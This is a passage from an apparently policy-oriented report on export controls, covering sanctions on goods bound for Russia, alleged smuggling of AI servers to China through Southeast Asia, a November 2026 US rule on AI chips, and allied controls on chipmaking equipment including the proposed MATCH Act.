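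Screening is weakest in some of the places that matter most. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level trade figures, and Kazakhstan's stopped in February 2024 (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, first edition of the KSE series). Innocent discrepancies are also common, because import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

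### What happened to Russia's imports

Korhonen and Simola (2024), in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, found that direct exports of high-priority goods to Russia from sanctioning countries fell by about 98 percent relative to similar goods that stayed legal. They used monthly data on machinery and electronics exports to Russia between 2018 and 2023 from 26 countries that had imposed sanctions and 14 that had not. They compared restricted goods with similar legal ones so that the general disruption of the war would affect both.

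Other countries made up some of the loss. Their exports of high-priority goods to Russia rose by about 110 percent relative to unrestricted goods, and leaving out China and Hong Kong gave a similar result. But the rise disappeared when the researchers used a method that handles months of no trade better and gives large flows more weight. Direct sales still fell by 87 percent under that method. Many small flows probably doubled or more, while the large ones grew no faster than trade in unrestricted goods.

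Researchers disagree about how Russia's total supply of listed goods changed. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to pre-war levels. Emlinger and Lefebvre find that by 2023 other suppliers had fully replaced the lost volume for 73 percent of the listed product codes. Astrov (2024) estimates that Russia's supply of listed goods in 2023 was between 60 and 170 percent of its 2021 level.

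The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In the French figure, a code for bearings counts as much as the code for processors, whereas the Kyiv institute adds up dollar values. They also draw on different sources. Emlinger and Lefebvre could use Russian import declarations up to June 2024, while the Kyiv researchers rely on reports from Russia's trading partners. The Kyiv researchers think these reports miss a meaningful amount of trade, especially from China and Hong Kong, so the true fall is probably smaller than their figure. The problem is worse for chips. Korhonen and Simola cite a comparison in which partners' figures showed trends similar to those in unpublished Russian customs records for most technology, but not for semiconductors.

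With that caution, integrated circuits seem to have been among the hardest goods to replace. Before the war, Russia bought about $20 million of tier 1 goods a month from the Netherlands. This rose to $63 million in December 2021, apparently because Russia was building a stockpile. Hong Kong has since become the largest supplier, but Risinger and colleagues find that its sales barely make up for the loss of Dutch sales alone. Russia had more success with production equipment, increasing its imports of computer-controlled machine tools. Earlier work by Simola found that its imports of machines that make semiconductors also rose.

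### Suppliers and prices

China supplied 25 to 30 percent of Russia's imports of listed goods before the war and now supplies 75 to 85 percent. *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia's Sanctioned Tech Imports* (The Moscow Times, 2026), citing Bloomberg, puts China's share of all sanctioned technology at 90 percent, up from about 80 percent a year earlier. Despite this larger share, China's exports of listed goods to Russia fell about 7 percent year on year in the first half of 2025, to $1.9 billion, according to SCEEUS, a Swedish research centre.

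Because Chinese factories make many of these goods, much of this trade consists of Chinese products replacing Western ones, which no Western customs service could have stopped. Hong Kong, by contrast, mostly re-exports goods made elsewhere. It took over the coalition's sales of processors and other integrated circuits, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of these chips are still Western products.

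Turkey and Central Asia are less important as routes for restricted goods to Russia than their reputation suggests, though some goods clearly pass through. Russia's imports of restricted goods from Turkey rose by 224 percent between 2021 and 2023 and those from Armenia rose elevenfold, both from a low base. The route is easy to see in some cases, such as navigation aids, where Armenia's imports from sanctioning countries rose in step with its exports to Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock find little evidence of large-scale rerouting through Russia's customs union with its neighbours. The main exception they identify is network equipment, which Sweden, the United States and Latvia sold to the region in growing amounts, mostly to Kazakhstan.

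Russia also pays more for the listed goods it imports. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that prices of listed goods from non-sanctioning countries rose by 122 percent, compared with 22 percent for goods from those countries overall. They attribute the 22 percent increase mainly to sellers' profit margins. A Bank of Finland study found that the median price of China's sanctioned exports to Russia rose by 87 percent from 2021 to 2024, while the median price of other countries' exports rose by only 9 percent, according to Fortune (2025). The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia grew by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent, so each bearing cost about twice as much.

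By 2025 Russia was paying China around four times what China's other customers paid for listed goods, a premium of around 300 percent. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices stayed below 50 percent for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that these results depend heavily on the method. A single customs code covers both cheap and expensive models, so the average price can rise because Russia is buying better ones.

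The Bank of Finland concluded that sanctions had limited Russia's access to critical goods. Higher prices are weaker evidence of that than lower quantities, because a government at war can pay more for a missile's chips if it can get them at all, and Russia evidently can get some. Risinger and Hilgenstock wrote in July 2026 that Ukrainian authorities still regularly find controlled Western components in Russian weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Russia imports more food, fewer machines as sanctions tighten* describes a catalogue of more than 5,000 foreign components from nearly 200 weapon systems, including chips from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices in Iskander missiles. A chip in a recently fired missile may have left its factory years earlier, so these finds do not show how well the controls work now.

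### How much the E5 contributed

The wider coalition was mostly responsible for the collapse in direct sales. Before the war, Russia's largest coalition suppliers of listed goods were Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland, none of which are in the E5. Most of these sales stopped in March 2022, more than a year before the five governments met in Ottawa. US controls on foreign-made chips apply to more than direct sales, but they don't depend on the E5 either.

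Korhonen and Simola's monthly estimates allow a rough comparison of exports to Russia of high-priority and other dual-use goods before and after the Ottawa agreement of June 2023. In May 2023, direct exports from sanctioning countries were about 90 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. In December, they were about 85 percent lower. Exports from other countries were higher than they would otherwise have been, by roughly 25 percent in May, which could be due to chance, and by more than 100 percent in December.

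Diversion through third countries, the problem the E5 set out to tackle, therefore seems to have grown in the group's first six months. This does not prove that the guidance failed, because the data end three months after its publication, the estimates include goods made in China, and diversion might have grown faster without it. None of these studies isolates the effect of the E5.

India responded most clearly to outside pressure. Its monthly sales to Russia of tier 3.A goods, such as electronic components and cameras, were between $1 million and $10 million in 2023, reached $137 million in August 2024, and fell to $7 million in September. In July, the US deputy treasury secretary had reportedly warned Indian banks about financing such trade, and Washington could cut off foreign banks that did so. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to this threat. The United States made the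 threat alone, using its power over the dollar, and needed no help from other customs services.

### Why the method suits AI chips poorly

The list already covers the most powerful AI processors, since BIS includes their control code, 3A090, among the classes of goods that fall under the 50 HS codes. But it does not single them out, because the same HS codes also cover items that BIS labels EAR99, which are on no control list. For example, a washing machine controller and a bare AI processor can both be shipped under HS code 8542.31. This overlap matters less for Russia, because the coalition wants to stop both, than for China, where most of the trade under that code is legal and officials want to find the small part that is not.

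Servers are even harder to identify by customs code, because code 8471.50 covers a computer's processing unit and specifies what else may be in the same housing, such as storage, but not which processors are inside. A rack of ordinary office servers and one full of AI processors can have the same code. AI servers cost many times more, so the declared value per unit might reveal them, unless the smuggler falsifies it along with the destination.

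The quantities involved also make chip smuggling hard to detect in trade figures. Russia needs a steady supply of components, and its total imports are small enough for a new supplier to stand out. The Texas smuggling case involved at least $160 million of processors over about eight months, or $20 million a month. Russia was paying about that much for Dutch circuits before the war, and those sales were conspicuous in its figures, but the same sum could go unnoticed in the electronics trade of a large Asian hub. Risinger and colleagues consider it unrealistic to separate re-exports to Russia from the legitimate trade of Hong Kong, Türkiye or the United Arab Emirates, and chip smuggling poses the same difficulty. Even small shipments can matter. BIS now requires a licence for Chinese companies to remotely access more computing power than about 760 H100 processors provide, and that many processors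 would fit in 95 servers of eight each.

The warning signs also work less well for AI chips. A Kazakh firm that began importing navigation equipment in March 2022 was easy to suspect of supplying Russia. A new firm placing a large first order for AI chips stands out less, because many such firms have been building data centres around the world since 2023, and most are genuine. Officials also have no equivalent of battlefield wreckage to show them which chips got through, because a diverted processor sits in a data centre that they usually cannot enter.

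Neither the E5 nor the four governments that wrote the list for Russia appear to have published a comparable list for goods bound for China. BIS's page on the shared list refers to related guidance on Russia, Belarus and Iran, and the British government suggests in its guidance that exporters can apply its advice on Russia to Belarus, Iran and North Korea. Neither source mentions extending the method to exports to China, which the British guidance names only as a place from which goods might reach Russia.

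## AI chips diverted to China through third countries

Customs codes are too broad to identify AI chips, so most public knowledge of their diversion to China comes from criminal cases. In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that two managers and a contractor at the Californian server maker Super Micro supplied Chinese buyers through a company in Southeast Asia, which ordered $2.5 billion of servers. The United States was the only E5 member on the alleged route.

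### How chips reach forbidden users

Most schemes need a false end user. This is a company that could lawfully own the servers, but it orders them as if for its own use and then sends them on. It may be a front company that exists only to hide the real buyer, but a working cloud provider is more convincing because a large order for AI servers fits its business.

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung described several routes to China when they charged nine people over AI server exports in August 2026. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 processors reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Some defendants had set up a company in Japan to move the eight, and some allegedly built fake websites. The seller's staff have to visit any customer that buys more than eight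 such servers, so the defendants may have chosen that number to avoid a visit.

Smugglers also have to get the goods past freight handlers and customs officers. In the Texas case, workers allegedly relabeled Nvidia processors with an invented brand name. The Super Micro defendants allegedly had a logistics company move servers into unmarked boxes. Relabeling and repacking cost little, and officers rarely open a crate whose papers look ordinary.

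A Chinese group can buy AI chips through a foreign subsidiary. That sale needs a US licence, as BIS reminded exporters in May 2026, so the seller has to find out who ultimately owns the buyer. Ownership is harder to trace when a regional group has several local companies. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

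Chinese companies can also rent computing power from chips that stay outside China, which leaves customs officers no shipment to stop. Industry sources in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their users. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some customer information and limits Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer.

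### How many chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The newest figures come from the cases themselves, and most are in dollars.

| Case | Alleged scale | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | More than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips | US criminal investigation; no charges against the company |
| Super Micro | Servers worth $2.5 billion | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
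| California | Servers worth $300 million | One man charged by early October |
| Texas | Processors worth at least $160 million | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others pleaded not guilty |
| Taiwan | 74 servers delivered, 56 stopped | Nine people charged |

The California case comes from *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Adding up the table's figures could count the same servers twice, because prosecutors now connect the Super Micro scheme to Megaspeed.

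Assuming a rough price of $300,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight processors, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 to 8,300 servers, containing 40,000 to 67,000 processors. However, when the charges became public, an FBI official spoke of only "hundreds of servers", which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of dummy servers that prosecutors describe.

In June 2025, the think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China by all routes in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

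The bottom of that range now looks too low, at least for 2025. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million went to China in about three weeks that spring. At the prices above, they would have held 8,000 to 14,000 processors.

Even the median estimate of diverted chips would be easy to miss in regional trade. The Australian start-up Firmus and the Singaporean operator DayOne plan a single campus on the Indonesian island of Batam that could receive up to 170,000 processors (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*).

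### The Super Micro case

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies the defendants as Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California in March 2026, but Chang remained at large.

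Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them for China, although nobody involved had a licence to send them there.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had room for everything it was buying. For an audit in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China.

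They allegedly used some of the same dummies when the Commerce Department came to inspect in December 2025. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the warehouse, using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attaching them to the dummies and boxes. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit, according to the indictment as described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

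Nearly all BIS end-use checks take place after shipment, so the same trick could work in other cases. A replica with the right serial number on a sticker can fool an inspector who only compares serial numbers. Switching on a few machines would expose a replica, but this takes longer and needs a room with enough power.

Prosecutors have not explained what first made them suspicious. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 8 December 2026 that the investigation had lasted more than a year (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). It therefore probably began before the inspection, and the officers may have known what they were looking at.

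The Department of Justice credits the FBI, BIS and its own national security lawyers with the investigation. It names no foreign authority, although an FBI official promised to keep working with "international partners". American officers normally need a host government's consent to inspect a warehouse, so at least one government in the region probably helped.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial.

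The indictment of 8 December added Shuwei Shao, who owns a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors describe as affiliated with Megaspeed and the Chinese military. Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. He and Chang are fugitives. Neither Megaspeed nor Super Micro is a defendant. The Straits Times reports that Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it blocked Megaspeed from its business in February 2025. If so, Megaspeed is probably not Company-1, which received its $510 million of servers more than two months later.

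### Investigations in the transit countries

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would receive servers that its law minister valued at about $390 million. Under fraud law, prosecutors there can punish a lie to a supplier without having to enforce American export law.

American officials and local law enforcement visited Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. But in November 2026 Singapore's authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts for their own 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies.

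Both accounts can be true. A joint visit lets officers see the premises, but a fraud case also needs payment records and suppliers' emails, many of which are in the United States. American prosecutors building their own case have reason not to share this evidence. Senior officials from the two countries have since discussed Megaspeed in Washington and agreed to continue.

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Megaspeed's local arm was not under investigation because Malaysia had neither "credible evidence" nor a formal request from abroad. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left. By 19 November, Malaysia was investigating the local arm, according to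 AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

The United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist on 24 November. In response, Malaysia had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Operators are more likely to act on a notice from the agency that approved their projects than on an American blacklist.

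Indonesian police searched the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary in Indonesia earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request, a senior Indonesian official told Soeriaatmadja. They found server racks that appeared to be still packed, but no processors. The official, who spoke anonymously, alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet. No court has tested that account.

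Taiwan had the clearest success, because 56 of the servers in the Keelung case never left the island. Super Micro says its cooperation with Taiwanese authorities led to the arrest of two of its former employees there. Prosecutors want the maximum prison term of five years for four of the nine defendants, including an Nvidia manager who allegedly authorised the release of the processors. Conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in the United States, so a smuggler risks a far shorter sentence in Taiwan. Five years in prison would still be a more serious penalty than the fines common in the E5 countries.

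### The US rule of November 2026

BIS released its new rule on 16 November 2026, four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his links to a former Megaspeed executive. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down. The rule took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

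The licence requirement for AI chips covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region, without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. British and Australian competitors also need a licence, because the exemption does not extend to E5 partners.

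The other part, which applies worldwide, is the 12-million-unit limit on the computing power that data centres may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres, which share work and data as one system, count together towards the limit.

Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100 processors in Johor and 400 in Batam. Each H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the Johor site provides about 7.9 million and the Batam site 6.3 million. Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but if the two are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the supplier needs a licence.

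A later change of use also requires a licence, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by finding its Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

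Enforcing the second part will be difficult because a new contract can switch a server from a permitted to a forbidden use without any physical change, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary outside China. BIS therefore expects chip sellers and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. It may also put the companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. A government can reduce the risk of such penalties by acting against evaders itself, but it first has to know who they are.

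### Trade agreements and the meaning of "alignment"

The United States has also written export controls into trade deals. In February 2026 it signed an agreement with Taiwan that includes provisions on aligning the two sides' controls (Yee 2026, *The U.S.-Taiwan ART’s Export Control Puzzle*). Malaysia had accepted a clause on aligning with US controls in its October 2025 trade agreement. Under the Taiwan agreement and a memorandum from January, the United States agreed to cut its reciprocal tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. Taiwan agreed to lower its trade barriers, and Taiwanese firms pledged to invest at least $250 billion.

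The meaning of "alignment" is disputed. On a narrow reading, Taiwan would amend its control list to cover the same chips and machines as the American list, but could still decide each licence itself. On a broader reading, it would also refuse the same buyers, apply the same rules to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and copy each later American change. Either version could include a duty to investigate violations. That duty matters more for preventing diversion than identical lists, which do not stop a smuggler who lies about the buyer.

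In January 2025, after chips made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had reached the blacklisted Chinese company Huawei, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a rule on when foundries must presume that a chip is an AI processor. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs a US House committee on China, pressed BIS to clarify that the rule was still in force. With a senior US legislator still seeking that clarification, Taiwanese officials could hardly be sure what they were supposed to align with.

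BIS settled the matter in November by amending the rule. Under the broad reading, Taiwan would have had to follow that amendment, even though it took effect within three days of its release. TSMC has to obey the US rule anyway, because the foreign direct product rule covers its chips. Alignment would mainly add a Taiwanese regulator and Taiwanese penalties, which are useful when the evidence and suspects are in Taiwan.

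### Intelligence, trade terms and threats

Threats have produced the fastest visible response. Within a day of the rule's release, a Thai vice-minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres because Thailand did not want to become a hub for shipping American chips to China. Before the rule took effect, Malaysia had told its data centres to comply. These are still only statements and instructions, and a government that wants to avoid punishment may also prefer not to find out how many chips have passed through its territory.

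Trade terms work more slowly but give the other government something in return. The Keelung charges came six months after Taiwan signed its agreement, though nothing suggests that prosecutors acted because of it. A tariff cut is also a poorly targeted reward, because it applies to a country's goods in general and withdrawing it over one badly handled smuggling case would also hurt the United States.

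Shared intelligence costs less than the other two methods, which may achieve little without it. Indonesian police searched a specific office because the FBI had asked them to. Malaysia, by contrast, could say for days that it had received neither evidence nor a request. In November, Johari asked for names and shipping manifests before his officials would act, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." The request was reasonable, but Malaysia could also have checked its own records, since for the previous 16 months it had required permits for chips leaving the country.

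Sharing such evidence early is risky because someone in the receiving agency could warn the company, which would then hide the servers and weaken the American case. The E5 governments trust each other enough to manage this risk among themselves, but that helps little when the servers are in a country outside the group, such as Indonesia.

### Objections from the region and from industry

Singapore's government defended the country as a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law. It does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Its complaint about American assistance implies that Washington should share more information before it penalises a whole country. BIS could answer that it had already helped inspect Megaspeed in 2025 and diversion through the region allegedly continued. The licence requirement still burdens honest buyers in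 all five countries.

The cost is highest in Malaysia, where data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. Even before the rule appeared, bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for new data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half the capacity customers had signed up for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

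Those forecasts come from people who invest or work in the industry, and some of the lost projects would mainly have served Chinese AI companies, whose business the rule is meant to restrict. Data centres with other customers may lose little, and the exemption for recommender systems protects some of the Chinese demand. Johari himself thought the rules would give investors "clear direction".

Industry's complaints about uncertainty are stronger. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for more guidance on the licences. An executive at the American data-centre company Digital Realty pointed out that the rule is still interim and that BIS may change it after the comment period. Morrison Foerster also objects that BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely were legal. An operator that took legal advice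 in 2025 and rented to a Chinese customer may now learn that BIS thinks it broke the law.

There is some doubt about who drafted the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." If BIS's specialists had little part in drafting it, they may not be able to give reliable answers to foreign officials who call with questions.

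### What the other E5 members have contributed

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have publicly done little about AI chip diversion. The Justice Department credited none of them in the Super Micro case, and press accounts of the Megaspeed investigation mention authorities in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. The four countries' documented contributions are mostly domestic. The United Kingdom and New Zealand have put AI processors on their control lists, and Canada has let a BIS analyst work alongside its customs officers. The four may also have supplied intelligence that nobody has acknowledged.

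The other Five Eyes governments could do more where their own companies are involved. Firmus is not exempt from the new licence requirement unless it has a US parent, so its supplier will probably need BIS's approval to send processors to Batam. Australian officials can ask Firmus who will rent the processors and, if Australian law allows, pass the answer to BIS. BIS would have a harder time getting the same information from a company based in Jakarta.

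## Chipmaking equipment, software and materials made outside the Five Eyes

The Australian government can question Firmus about its customers because Firmus is Australian. The E5 governments have less power over the companies that sell chipmaking equipment. Five firms make most of it: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in California, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand have no equipment maker of that size.

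### Who supplies what

The shares of sales below are rounded industry estimates for 2024 and 2025. Analysts define these markets differently, so some figures could be off by several percentage points.

| Step or input | Main suppliers | Approximate share of world sales |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | Netherlands 90%, including all extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines |
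| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam (US); Tokyo Electron, Kokusai (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) | US 50%, Japan 25–30%, Netherlands 10% |
| Etching | Lam, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 60%, Japan 30% |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials (US); Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec (Japan) | US 65%, Japan 15–20% |
| Optics for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | Germany 100% |
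| Photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm (Japan) | Japan 80–90% |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan); Siltronic (Germany); SK Siltron (South Korea) | Japan 50%; the others 10–20% each |
| Working memory (DRAM) | Samsung, SK Hynix (South Korea); Micron (US) | South Korea 70%, US 20–25% |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens (German-owned, run largely from the US) | US 60–65%, Siemens 13% |
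| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan 70% or more |

American companies make roughly 40 percent of all chipmaking equipment by value, and Japanese and Dutch companies make most of the rest. The United States is therefore the only E5 member with a large share. Britain has important specialists, such as Edwards, which makes vacuum pumps used in many chip factories, and Arm, which licenses processor designs. Canada, Australia and New Zealand sell little that a chip factory could not buy elsewhere.

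The overall share matters less than it might seem, because a factory needs a machine for every step. A company that cannot print the pattern has no use for an etching machine. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and on light sources from its own plant in San Diego. The German, Dutch and US governments could each stop production. In practice the Dutch government decides where finished machines go, because Zeiss can generally send mirrors to ASML within the EU without an export licence. The San Diego plant helps explain why the United States can claim jurisdiction over machines assembled in the Netherlands.

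### How allied controls moved closer to American ones

The October 2022 rules stopped the three Californian companies from supplying advanced Chinese plants but left Tokyo Electron and ASML largely free to continue. On 27 January 2023, after months of US persuasion, the US, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding in Washington, but they have never published a text. The understanding was probably a shared view of which machines mattered, and Japan and the Netherlands then wrote that view into their own laws.

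Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, with easier terms for exports to about 40 friendly countries. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered some deposition equipment and ASML's newer immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water and are one generation behind EUV. Neither government named China in its rules.

In October 2023 BIS extended US controls to two more ASML models, both older immersion machines, by applying its zero threshold for American content when they were bound for advanced Chinese plants. ASML needed US licences for those sales until September 2024, when the Dutch government introduced its own requirement for both models and the American one no longer applied, returning the licensing decision to the Netherlands. The Dutch government added more measuring and inspection equipment to its controls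 in April 2025.

BIS offered the same arrangement to more countries in December 2024. It extended the foreign direct product rule to specified foreign-made equipment that contains a chip made with US technology, as nearly all such equipment does. It exempted more than 30 countries whose controls it considered adequate, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the four E5 members other than the United States. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. A Korean deposition machine for an advanced plant in Shanghai might need an American licence, while a Japanese one would need only a Japanese licence. The exemption allows a sale that Japan approves to go ahead even if BIS would have refused it.

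Germany and South Korea needed different treatment. Germany makes few complete chipmaking machines but many essential parts. It imposed its own controls on several quantum and semiconductor items in July 2024, and the EU added many such items to its common control list in late 2025.

South Korea has more to lose as a buyer, since Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their memory chips at plants in China that run on American equipment. Those plants once received it without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires licences for Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants in China and controls their capacity and level of technology. This gives Washington great influence over the Korean companies without any change in Korean law. (Taiwan has promised to align its controls as part of its trade agreement.)

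### Differences that remain in 2026

In its report to Congress for fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged a continuing "lack of alignment" with partners and allies. It described chipmaking equipment and components as a particular concern but named no country or product.

Older lithography machines are the best-known difference. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but it still sells DUV machines there. A factory can print finer features with an immersion DUV machine by exposing each layer several times, though this takes longer and produces more faulty chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has no EUV machines, but BIS says it offers processes down to 7 nanometres. Older equipment can therefore make chips that American officials want to stop China from producing.

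The US Entity List restricts sales of even ordinary American machines to the buyers it names, while Japan and the Netherlands mainly control particular types of item. Both countries have catch-all powers over other items, but these usually require a link to weapons or a military user. A Dutch or Japanese supplier can therefore often sell a machine that is not on its government's control list to a plant that Applied Materials cannot supply.

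Components are a longer-term problem because China's toolmakers need valves, pumps, lenses and precision stages for their own machines, and allied control lists mostly describe complete equipment. The US House of Representatives' draft *MATCH Act* (2026) argues that such toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine partly from parts of older ASML machines. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, but old machines can evidently be worth buying for their parts.

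Servicing may matter most in the short term, since advanced machines depend on their makers' engineers. Since October 2022, US rules have barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese plants without a licence. Dutch and Japanese engineers have more freedom, though they may need licences for controlled parts and technology. Withdrawing these engineers would affect machines that China has already paid for, so the measure would be powerful but hard for an ally to accept.

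### The case for forcing alignment, and the allies' answer

According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts called existing controls a "patchwork" aimed at particular companies, and said Beijing uses front companies to get around them. He also said that US restrictions on equipment are stronger than those of close allies and put American companies last. Banning sales of a type of machine to all of China would address the use of front companies, but removing the disadvantage to American companies would require the allies to give up sales as well.

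The Dutch object mainly to the United States deciding their export controls for them. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said that the Netherlands sets its own export control and national security policy. The country had already restricted some DUV machines, so its officials can fairly say that they accept the aim but disagree about how far to go.

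The Dutch government and ASML also dispute the benefit of restricting sales. The finance minister, Eelco Heinen, maintains that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage, according to The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. This is plausible for etching and deposition, where Chinese companies such as Naura have grown quickly under the existing controls. It is less convincing for lithography, because China was already spending heavily to replace ASML and would have continued anyway. It is more useful to compare the machines China would lose now with how many years sooner a ban might lead it to build its own.

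ASML could also lose a lot of revenue. China provided nearly a third of it last year, Stanciuc reports. The investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because of the proposed law (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). The cut is much smaller than China's present share, perhaps because the bank already expected that share to fall.

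An ally that adopts matching controls may also face Chinese restrictions on materials. China announced licensing requirements for gallium and germanium exports shortly before Japan's controls took effect, and it has since restricted rare earths, which toolmakers need for magnets and lasers.

### The MATCH Act and the defence bill

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set a deadline instead of relying on persuasion. House members introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Nineteen Republicans and nine Democrats have co-sponsored it.

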